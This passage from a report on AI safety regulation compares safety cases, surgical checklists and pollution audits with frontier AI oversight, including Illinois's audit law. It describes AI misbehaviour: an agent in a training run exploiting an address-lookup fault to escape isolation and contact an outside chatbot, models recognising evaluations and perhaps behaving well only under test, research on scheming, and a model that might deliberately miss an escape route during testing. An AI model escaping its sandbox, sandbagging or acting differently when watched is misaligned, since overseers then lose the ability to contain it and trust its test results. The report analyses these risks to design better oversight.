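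Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Nobody can prove that, but it is convincing, since hazard H73 was already on the list and the fuel and the hot pipe were close together. He also thought that military safety cases in general had become dangerous because they lulled people into a false sense of security. Newsom gave the same reason, without evidence, for vetoing SB 1047, and the Nimrod is a real example of what he feared. However, the RAF had flown the aircraft for over 30 years without a safety case and would presumably have kept doing so, so the bad case probably did most of its damage by wasting the best chance to find the fault.

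### What Haddon-Cave wanted to change

Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the ministry keep them but change how it made them:

- The armed forces and their regulator should write the cases themselves instead of paying industry to do it.
- The people who fly and maintain the aircraft should have a major role.
- Each type of aircraft should have one short, readable case, which staff keep up to date for as long as it flies.
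- The effort should be in proportion to the risk.
- The name should change to "Risk Case", to remind authors that they are managing risk and not assuming safety.

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted almost all of them, according to his speech in the UK Judiciary's *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*. But Feakins and colleagues point out that the ministry rejected his proposal for risk cases. His criticisms also reached other industries. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, for example, includes the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case in an appendix to its guide for inspectors.

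His advice to involve the people closest to the system applies only partly to AI. A developer's engineers know the model best and should write its safety case. But aircrew have the strongest personal reason to get the answer right, since they will be on board, while most of the people a dangerous AI model could hurt don't work for the company that built it.

Haddon-Cave also passed on a list of traps from Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York. One is the "apologetic" safety case, in which a developer admits that something doesn't work as intended but explains why this is acceptable. OpenAI's note on GPT-5.3-Codex fits this description quite well. In it, OpenAI conceded a weakness in internal monitoring and then explained why the framework required no more. Such an explanation can be correct, but a reviewer should be suspicious when redesign would be expensive.

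### Piper Alpha and the evidence for safety cases

Britain's offshore industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea on July 6, 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that operators prepare a safety case for each installation, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992. An installation cannot operate until the regulator accepts its safety case. This requirement is much stronger than the European AI rules, which let a developer release a model without anyone's approval.

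British waters have not had another platform disaster on that scale. This is encouraging but weak evidence that safety cases work, because such disasters were rare before 1988 too. Britain also made other changes at about the same time, including compulsory emergency valves on pipelines and a new regulator, so the record can't be attributed to safety cases alone. An accepted safety case did not guarantee good practice. Between 2004 and 2007 the Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 offshore installations and found that companies varied widely in how well they maintained safety-critical equipment.

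Cullen encountered the method's weaknesses when he investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Witnesses told him that safety cases written by outside consultants were "completely ineffective" and that auditors checked paperwork but not what happened in practice. One former railway inspector said that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Haddon-Cave found much the same problems in military aviation eight years after Cullen began reporting on the crash.

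Supporters of safety cases accept that nobody has shown how much they help. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins searched for research on whether safety cases are a better use of money and effort than other safety work, and found very little. The main study of their effectiveness relied on interviews and on earlier literature that contained little systematic research. Reports of successful projects amounted to "detailed anecdotes". Companies rarely publish their cases, and no manager will pay to develop the same aircraft twice to compare two methods.

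The evidence of benefit is weak, but Habli and colleagues think safety cases certainly change engineers' work, if only by taking money from something else. They hypothesize that a clearer argument would add little for a familiar system, such as an aircraft's brakes, but would reduce accidents with a new one, such as software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. If so, AI might benefit more than most fields, though a bad argument is also harder to spot when the system is unfamiliar.

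Sujan and colleagues (2016) reviewed safety cases in six British industries and concluded that hospitals might do best to use them to set out risks rather than to prove to a regulator that care is acceptably safe. This is close to Haddon-Cave's risk case. A hospital that only has to describe its risks has less reason to hide them, but a regulator that never judges whether those risks are acceptable loses its power to stop something dangerous.

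### The method comes to AI

Researchers began proposing safety cases for frontier AI in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, support the idea but think AI researchers have adopted the name without following the method as closely.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases start too late. In most of them, developers argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests have not found a serious problem. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, as well as because it passed its tests. For AI, those decisions would include what to leave out of the training data and whether to choose a design whose reasoning people can't follow. Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case covering help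 with weapons of mass destruction and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Their case requires evidence from development, release and the period afterwards.

The Hugging Face breach supports this objection, because a safety case written only for a model's release would not have covered the research model behind most of the attack. But evidence from development may also be weak. An aircraft engineer can calculate the effect of moving a hot pipe, but nobody can calculate how a model will behave after some biology papers are removed from its training data.

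Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who commented on SB 1047, has a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't, which is roughly what happened with the Nimrod. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case gathers evidence about risk from the start. They are right about proper cases, but Greenblatt is worried about what people will do under pressure to release.

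Under one influential AI proposal, reviewers would read a "risk case" arguing that the model is dangerous alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were designed to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence rejected them. This is a fair objection to the term, but not to hearing the opposing argument. Such an argument might have helped with the Nimrod, because someone paid to argue that the aircraft was dangerous could have started with the hazards marked "Open".

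Regulators also need a rule for how much risk is acceptable. British safety law requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues think this rule could help with AI dangers so severe that any chance of them seems intolerable. It may help less than they hope, because applying it requires knowing how much a safeguard reduces the risk. A $30 million safeguard that lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million is worth the money if the catastrophe would do more than $30 trillion of damage, but no test can show that the reduction is one in a million rather than one in a billion.

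### What OpenAI has adopted

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Because the proposal covers training, it addresses part of the York group's criticism.

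On November 18, OpenAI described its current safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the review covers both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI says it will stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short. An internal safety group can check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Unlike an offshore operator, OpenAI doesn't need an outside regulator to accept its conclusions.

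During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring a model because it does not yet trust the model to avoid harm on its own. On September 20, the isolation failed when an agent on a training task exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and added two independent barriers.

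The company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is good evidence for a safety case because anyone with access can time it. But in September most of the delay came while people were dealing with the alert, so the safety case would also need evidence of how quickly staff give the order.

### Why test results may prove less for AI

Engineers understand why fuel burns when it touches a hot pipe, so they can identify the danger before a fire occurs. AI developers often have to discover a model's failures by testing it, and each more capable model may fail in new ways. Feakins and colleagues also doubt that mathematical proofs of correctness, which are already hard for ordinary software, will work for large general-purpose models.

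Testing alone can't easily rule out rare failures. If a model passes all 3,000 of its tests, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is one in 1,000, so it could still fail up to 1,000 times in a million similar requests. That limit also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

Unlike an aircraft's fuel pipe, an AI model might change its behaviour because it is being inspected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that considers this possibility doesn't necessarily behave better because of it, but a clean result could now mean either that the model would also behave well outside tests or that it behaved well because it suspected a test.

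Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would behave dangerously in nine out of ten tests. One clean test should lower their estimate to about 1%. Now suppose a dangerous model suspects it is being tested in 96% of tests and always behaves well when it does. The same clean result lowers the estimate only to 9.7%.

More tests would help if the model failed to recognise tests at random. Over 100 tests, a dangerous model would then fail to recognise about four, and would probably behave dangerously in at least one of them. But the tests it fails to recognise may be mild ones that would not prompt dangerous behaviour anyway. The problem also affects evidence that a safeguard works. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method cut scheming, or covertly pursuing the wrong aims, from over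 10% to under 1%. Some of that fall could have occurred because the models got better at recognising tests.

Developers can partly get around this by making tests look more like ordinary work. Before OpenAI lets staff use a model outside its isolated systems, it replays records of real coding sessions to see how the model behaves, according to 日本時事新聞. It also has its strongest models try to break out of the isolation, which tests the barriers without relying on the model's good behaviour. However, a model could deliberately fail to find an escape route so that the route stays open.

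## Measured results elsewhere: surgical checklists, pollution planning and pollution audits

Habli and colleagues found almost no research measuring whether safety cases work. Researchers have been able to measure the effects of three other kinds of compulsory safety paperwork, because the harms involved were common enough to count. Hospitals in Ontario reported using a surgical checklist in nearly every operation, yet deaths did not fall by a statistically significant amount. American factories that had to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals cut their releases more than other factories did, even where the law did not require them to carry out the plans. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution audits were often false. After the regulator and a team of economists changed how auditors were assigned and paid, the audits became more accurate and the dirtiest factories polluted less.

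### A checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. Before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, the surgical team stops to confirm aloud that it has taken basic precautions, such as checking the patient's identity, giving antibiotics and counting the sponges.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in cities as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11% to 7%.

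The researchers also recorded whether staff took six of the precautions. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. Correct use of antibiotics rose from 56% to 83%, partly because three hospitals began giving them in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. Earlier studies had found that correct use alone cuts wound infections by between 33% and 88%, so the checklist could plausibly have prevented some infections.

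One hospital's results are harder to explain. Its staff already took all six precautions for 94% of patients, and that figure did not change, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The checklist also made teams introduce themselves and discuss the operation beforehand. These steps may have helped, though the researchers could not measure them. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew about the study. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the results, but staff without an observer still knew their hospital was taking part.

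The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist. Most of the fall in deaths came from the four hospitals in low- and middle-income countries, where the death rate dropped from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in high-income countries, which are the better guide to what Ontario could expect, it dropped from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that could be due to chance.

### Ontario makes hospitals report

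From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals over two three-month periods, one ending three months before each hospital adopted its checklist and the other starting three months after. The Ontario percentages are adjusted for differences between patients.

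| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or operations after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Who recorded what staff did | Trained data collectors and surgical teams | The hospitals' own staff |

Hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% after that. Those reports made the policy look like a great success.

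Ontario's death rate was lower from the start, partly because about 60% of its patients went home the same day, compared with about 10% in the earlier study. But deaths did not fall significantly among patients who stayed in hospital or among emergency patients, who had the most to gain.

The checklist may still have saved lives in Ontario. The best estimate was a 9% fall in the odds of death, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would easily justify the effort of reading out a checklist. But the Ontario figures rule out an effect close to the halving of deaths seen in the eight hospitals.

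*Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives the two main explanations in its subtitle, "Overpromised or Underdelivered?"

The case for "underdelivered" starts with the compliance figures. At each hospital a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether a team had completed the checklist. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, doubted the figures in an editorial accompanying the Ontario study, and The Hospitalist reported his doubts under the headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. When one Dutch hospital made the checklist compulsory, staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by about three quarters for patients whose checklist was complete and did not fall for the others. Urbach and colleagues caution that much of this gap probably reflects which patients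 got a full checklist. For example, a team rushing to save someone who is bleeding to death has less time to fill in a form.

Training may matter too. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran some educational programme, but the province did not require formal team training. The other studies that found large benefits either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checklists covering care from before the operation until the patient went home. The eight hospitals in the first study had also agreed to take part, with support from their administrators and a local doctor in charge. Hospitals that want a checklist will probably use it better than those that introduce one because they have to report good figures on a government website.

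Some critics also attacked the study's method. In a reply published by Longwoods, a group that included a doctor who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada warned that the study might do patients a disservice. Criticism of the short follow-up is reasonable, since teams may need more than a few months to get used to a new routine. However, Urbach's team got similar results with longer and shorter periods, and hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that adopted it late.

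"Overpromised" is also plausible, because thousands of hospitals have adopted checklists and some will improve by luck. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three. If just those six had published their results, the checklist would have looked very effective.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Either way, Ontario tracked whether staff had completed a form, which provided very little evidence about whether patients were safer.

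### Plans that factories could ignore

In the 1990s, 14 American states passed laws that made factories plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. These laws are a very pure form of management-based regulation, because a state could require a plan and let the factory decide whether to carry it out. Given the evidence from Ontario, one might expect factories to write the plans and then ignore them.

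*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) tested this with data on just over 31,000 factories. Factories covered by the laws cut their total releases more than other factories did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by changing a process to use less solvent. *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (Coglianese and Nash) reports that, in Bennear's related work, the covered factories reduced toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable ones.

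The most likely reason is that looking for savings costs money. Suppose it costs a factory $150,000 to study how it uses solvents, and there is a one in ten chance that the study will reveal a change worth $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so a sensible manager won't pay for it. If the state requires 100 such factories to do the study, about ten will find the change. They will make it voluntarily, because the study is already paid for and the change is profitable. Together the factories spend $15 million and gain $10 million, so the law costs them $5 million, and the public gets cleaner air and water in return.

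Letting factories choose whether to carry out their plans may even have helped, since a factory that only has to write down its options loses nothing by finding an expensive one. Regulators or neighbours who learn from a plan that a factory knows how to halve its emissions can also ask why it hasn't.

It is less obvious how long such an effect should last. A factory will find its easiest savings in the first plan or two, so later plans should achieve less. But some participants at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe expected the largest gains to come later, when a company next redesigned a product or production line and could use what it had learned.

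The evidence has some weaknesses. The states that passed planning laws may have differed from other states in other ways. The data come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which factories report their own releases. A factory could also avoid a planning law by cutting its use of a listed chemical to just below the law's threshold. For example, a factory that replaced 12,000 pounds of one solvent with 6,000 pounds each of two others might escape the law without making anyone safer.

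Other planning schemes did less well. Coglianese and Nash describe one that the US Environmental Protection Agency set up with metal-finishing companies in 1998. About 300 companies joined and showed large improvements since 1992, but many of those improvements predated the programme. The same problem arises with AI developers, most of which had safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. In a separate survey of 3,200 factories, managers whose customers had made them adopt environmental management systems reported progress on energy use, recycling and spills, but on other measures they did no better than managers without such a system.

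Coglianese and Nash conclude that the effects of making companies plan range from clearly positive to none. Many experts at their conference thought the biggest environmental gains required a company to invest heavily or change its business strategy, and doubted that planning alone would persuade it to do either.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution in the factory's air and wastewater, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

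Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. They could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing a false report. Even so, many were evidently not taking all the measurements. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, while doing one properly cost about $800 at a typical textile plant.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with the regulator at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half the factories to a new audit system and left the rest under the old one. Random assignment makes this study much stronger evidence than the work on checklists or planning.

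The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, about $900, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half got about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter got $700.

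### Readings just below the limit

The researchers also sent the engineers to factories still using the old system, to find out how honest reporting was under it. The table shows the results for particles in chimney smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

| Factories under the old system | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 7% | 59% |
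| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% |

Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, but the engineers did not find the same cluster. They would have found it if there were an innocent explanation, such as factories saving money by cleaning their smoke just enough to pass, or the state setting the limit where most factories already were.

The better explanation is that auditors made the numbers up. An auditor who hasn't measured anything still has to report a number. A reading of 170 would get the client into trouble and a reading of 20 might look suspicious, but 140 is safe. This would also explain why some factories were much cleaner than their auditors reported, since making up a plausible number takes less work than measuring the real one.

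Across all the pollutants, 29% of the readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, but 39% of the auditors' smoke readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly at the factories where it had a fixed fee and faced repeat readings. The problem with the old system was therefore mostly its incentives rather than a shortage of honest or competent auditors. Rules about auditors' qualifications would not have fixed that problem, which matters for any law that makes AI audits compulsory.

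### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's pattern of penalties, which made an honest audit a much greater threat to a very dirty factory than to a slightly dirty one. When inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's responses were a closure notice or an order to cut off the factory's power. For readings less than 50% over the limit, under 10% of responses were that severe.

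The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers tested them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for all the factories in the new system. The size of the fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and roughly halves if the most extreme readings are capped. The experiment lasted only two years, and in a longer one the engineers might have started taking bribes too.

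Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and had a benefit of about $7,300. They call these figures tentative, partly because they left out the running costs of pollution controls.

### Why some of the mandates worked

The reason each harm had persisted explains these results better than whether anyone checked compliance. The pollution planning laws worked even though factories reported their own releases and could ignore their own plans.

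Factories that wasted solvent were losing money without knowing it. Once a law made them look for the waste, they reduced it because doing so saved them money. Gujarat's dirtiest factories already knew they were polluting, and cleaning up would cost them money, so another plan would have been useless. Reducing their pollution required a regulator with accurate readings and the power to shut them down.

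Surgical teams, by contrast, wanted their patients to live and knew that antibiotics prevent infections, but they sometimes forgot to give them or gave them at the wrong time. A reminder can fix that if the team stops and listens. Ontario's reporting rule gave hospitals a reason to say that teams had done this, but much less reason to make sure they had.

AI developers probably have all of these problems: hazards they have not looked for, hazards they know about but would lose money by fixing, and hazards they could fix cheaply if the right person remembered at the right time. Requiring developers to write safety documents should help most with the first and last. In the Heron example, the biologist who noticed the missing test while drafting the framework is like the factory that found a way to use less solvent. The six-week delay that cost $30 million is more like a chimney filter in Gujarat,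 and the company has little reason to accept it unless someone can check the result and punish a breach.

### How much of this applies to AI

The effects of AI safety laws would be hard to measure in these ways. Ontario had roughly 700 deaths after surgery in each three-month period, which was still too few to tell whether a 9% fall was real. Frontier AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of the kind these laws describe, so there is no death rate to compare before and after a law. A randomised trial is also unrealistic because only 12 AI companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, whereas the Gujarat trial had 473 factories to divide into two groups.

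Regulators could instead measure something that happens more often than a catastrophe, as Haynes's team did when it recorded whether patients got antibiotics. For AI, this might be how often a filter misses a dangerous request, how long staff take to stop a runaway test, or how many security alerts they close without investigating. These are much better measures than the number of documents a company has published, but nobody knows how strongly they are related to the chance of a catastrophe. Doctors already knew from other studies that antibiotics prevent infections, while no comparable study shows that halving a filter's failure rate halves the risk of an attack with a biological weapon.

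The second difficulty is that the remedies were already known in all three fields. The surgical checklist required no new medicine, and Gujarat's factories could buy existing equipment. Some AI risks also have known remedies, such as restricting access to a model's files, keeping logs and deciding in advance who can stop a test. In June 2026, OpenAI staff traced a security alert to the test that later led to the Hugging Face breach, and let the test continue. A short checklist that made them ask whether an agent had reached the internet, and who had the authority to stop it, might have helped. But nobody has a proven way to make a highly capable model share its developer's aims, so there is no such method to put on a checklist.

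Repeat readings look like the easiest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy. An independent laboratory could rerun a random fifth of a developer's safety tests and compare the results. This would be easier than rechecking pollution in one respect, because a copy of a model is identical to the original, while a factory's smoke changes from day to day. It would also be harder, because a model that can detect a test could behave differently during it, which would make both the developer's and the laboratory's results misleading.

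Random checks also work better against repeated cheating than against a single lie. Suppose a developer misreports ten results and the laboratory has a one-in-five chance of rerunning each test. The chance that it misses all ten is about 11%. If the developer misreports one result, the chance of missing it is 80%, and a single result may be all that matters for a catastrophic risk. A regulator would do better to rerun every test that decides whether a model can be released, and check the rest at random.

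Looking for results bunched just inside a limit would be less useful. xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% on a test where the company's limit was 50%, which looks suspicious, but a single score could easily be honest. In Gujarat, the economists had hundreds of readings and a second set to compare them with. AI developers also choose their own limits and often express them in words, so in many cases there is no number for results to bunch near.

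Assigning auditors at random would be difficult with so few developers. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms shared the work, and an auditor could learn what it needed about a factory in a day's visit. An auditor might need months to understand one AI company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assigning an auditor for several years may work better in complicated fields. Paying auditors from a central fund would be simpler, because the state could charge developers a fee and hire the auditors itself.

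Better audits would still need to be backed by penalties. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator cut off power or water at least once to about 10% of the factories, so their owners had good reason to fear an accurate report. Under SB 53, California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, which for the largest companies is closer to the letter Gujarat sent to a factory slightly over the pollution limit than to a utility cutoff.

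## Outside checks in US law: audits in Illinois and approval bills in Congress

From January 2028, Illinois will make the largest AI developers hire an outside auditor every year, which no other American state requires. The auditor will mainly check whether a developer has obeyed the law and followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework and a dangerous model could still get a good report. Three proposals in Congress would let the federal government block a dangerous model, but none had become law by early December 2026.

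### What Illinois requires

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The bill had passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Much of its text repeats SB 53, including the definition of a critical safety incident. If Illinois officials read that definition as California's did, developers won't have to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

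The audit is the main addition. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these rules for it:

| | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue, from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify |
| What the auditor checks | Whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks, model reports, internal use and false statements, and how well its internal controls work |
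| Who can do it | A competent firm with experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and no financial interest in the developer |
| Who pays | The developer, which also chooses the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result |
| What the auditor sees | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted documents |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days of the developer receiving it |

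If the auditor finds a material breach, the report must describe and explain it and recommend improvements. The audit rules don't require the company to follow the recommendations, repeat a test or withdraw a model. But it is illegal for a company to break its own framework, and it can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315* (2026).

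An audit makes such a fine more likely, which matters most for smaller companies. In the earlier example, a company with $500 million in revenue gained $480,000 by skipping a test and releasing a model a week early, while a company with $20 billion gained $19.2 million. If an audit raises the chance of a $1 million fine from one in five to four in five, the expected fine rises from $200,000 to $800,000, which is enough to deter the smaller company. Even if the larger company were certain to be fined $3 million, the fine would be less than a sixth of its gain.

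Under the Illinois law, an auditor can't earn more for a favourable result, which fixes one fault that the Gujarat experiment exposed. But the developer still picks the auditor and can pick a different one next year, so an auditor that wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient. The law also appears to let the developer redact the copy it gives the attorney general. This is worse than SB 1047, which would have given the attorney general the full safety protocol on request.

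California has started by regulating the auditors instead. On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* explains that SB 813 has a state agency develop standards for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that would check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The coalition is an advocacy group that testified at hearings on both bills.

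California's agency has until January 1, 2028, to write its criteria. Illinois's audit duty begins the same day, so developers may have to choose their first auditors before anyone has agreed on what qualifies an auditor. SB 53 still doesn't require an audit, although the ASSURE Act, introduced in December, would add that requirement. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether to license auditors.

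### Compliance, adequacy and safety

An auditor can assess whether a company followed its plan (compliance), whether the plan is adequate (adequacy), or whether the model is safe (safety). A company can follow its plan even if the plan is inadequate and the model is unsafe.

Suppose Heron's developer had written a weaker framework than in the earlier examples. That framework requires one biological test, a multiple-choice quiz, and bars the release of any model that scores above 80%. Heron scores 74%, so the company releases it and reports the score. An auditor checking compliance finds the quiz, the answer sheets and a manager's signature, and correctly reports that the company followed its framework.

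A biologist judging whether the plan is adequate would reject it, because a quiz can't test troubleshooting. The laboratory trial from the earlier example would then show that the model isn't safe.

A company can also break the law when its model is harmless, for example by publishing its model report two weeks late. A compliance audit therefore gives only indirect evidence about danger. It is most useful when the framework contains a strict and relevant limit, because the company then has something to gain by ignoring that limit.

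Illinois audits mainly check compliance. An auditor could object if a developer's framework left out one of the ten required topics, such as internal use. But the developer only has to describe its approach to each topic, so a poor approach still complies. An ambitious auditor might get further with the ban on misleading statements. If Heron's developer had claimed that the quiz proved Heron couldn't help anyone make a weapon, the auditor could call that misleading, but a careful company would avoid the problem by reporting only the score.

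Illinois also lacks the clause, dropped from SB 53, that would have required auditors to check whether a framework was clear enough to judge. Even so, an auditor will have trouble certifying that a company kept its commitments if its framework doesn't make them clear.

### Can auditors do the work?

In 2026, outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and the company then extended it. This is encouraging, but those testers were specialists looking at one system, while a yearly audit has to cover the whole company.

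Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko (2026) interviewed people who doubted this would work. One was Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He thinks auditors who receive a million documents get no more done than auditors who receive none, because they mainly need "access to people".

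Illinois's access rule mentions materials but not interviews. An auditor could argue that it can't assess a company's internal controls without talking to staff, but the law would be clearer if it explicitly allowed interviews. The rule also lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on its premises. These restrictions protect secrets but make it harder to compare a claim in one document with a test result in another.

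Chiodo also worried that auditors working inside a company would make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of technology law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors would help, but it would also lose knowledge, because those who understand a company best will usually be those who have spent the longest there.

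They disagreed with Amodei about publication too. He wanted Anthropic to be able to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo thought any right to redact defeated the purpose. That seems too strict, since some details would help attackers. It would be better to let the company redact the public copy as long as the regulator gets everything.

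Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody else can judge that role's work. Many people with those skills work for the developers or used to. Illinois bars a financial interest between the audit firm and the developer, but it only requires the report to disclose the conflicts of individual staff. An auditor who still owned shares in a former employer could apparently work on its audit if the report disclosed the shares.

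Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the differences were small on average, but that models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work for an AI company. An auditor working from a company's offices might therefore see better behaviour than the public does. This doesn't affect a compliance audit, which checks whether the company ran a test and reported the score. But it does make it harder to judge whether a model is safe, as does the fact that many models now suspect they are being tested.

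Yearly audits come too late to stop a particular release. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and GPT-5.6 was ready for a broad launch in July. If an auditor had arrived in January 2027, customers would have been using GPT-5.3-Codex for eleven months. Yearly audits can still find a company's bad habits, such as closing security alerts without investigating them.

The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Krywko found no accepted standard for a rigorous AI audit. Ordinary auditing methods are probably good enough to check compliance, which mostly means comparing records with promises, but they offer little help in deciding whether a biological test is adequate.

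In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, tried to fill part of this gap by proposing four "assurance levels" for frontier AI audits. The lowest is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest involves continuous checks that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Grading audits is a good idea because otherwise two companies could both advertise a "clean audit" after checks of very different depth. But a grade reflects only how thorough the audit was, and at the top level nobody yet has methods that reliably detect a model's own deception.

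Cost is a smaller problem than any of these. If an audit took ten people six months at $400,000 a year each, it would cost $2 million. That is 0.4% of revenue for the smallest company covered and 0.01% for one that takes in $20 billion.

### Three federal bills

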